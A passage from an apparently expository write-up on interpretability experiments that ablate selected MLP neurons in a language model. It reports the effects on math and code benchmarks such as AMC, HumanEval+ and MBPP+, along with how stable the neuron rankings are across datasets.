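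RACE also leaves out neurons that consistently push against their block's output, though these can matter too. In a test without the Wikipedia filter, removing the five MLP neurons per layer that pushed hardest against the block's output lowered AMC to 35.1%, while removing RACE's five per layer lowered it to 29.1%. But with the filter and the larger sets of neurons, removing the opposing neurons had almost no effect.

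In another unfiltered test, removing five code neurons per layer lowered the HumanEval+ score from 83.5% to 0%, but lowered the score on MBPP+, the dataset used to choose the neurons, only from 82.3% to 74.3%. A model that had lost its ability to write Python should fail both. These neurons may instead affect how the model responds to the format of HumanEval+, so a lower score on a second dataset doesn't always mean that the neurons matter across the whole domain.

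Wang and colleagues also checked how many problems they needed for a stable ranking. The top 1% of MLP neurons from 10 MBPP+ problems had a Jaccard overlap of 0.58 with the top 1% from all 378, and this rose to 0.82 with 100 problems and 0.89 with 200. The smaller sets were part of the full set, which makes the overlap higher than it would be for two separate samples. Still, averaging over many examples can evidently give a stable list even when the lists for single examples vary as much as Li and Subramani found.

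Removing the selected neurons lowered performance on MBPP+ to 3.2% when the team had scored neurons at every token, but to 70.4% when it had scored them only at the first token of each answer.

These experiments show that neurons chosen on one dataset affect performance on another, but not that the second dataset would have produced the same list. To test this, researchers would have to rank the neurons separately on MBPP+ and HumanEval+ and compare the two lists.
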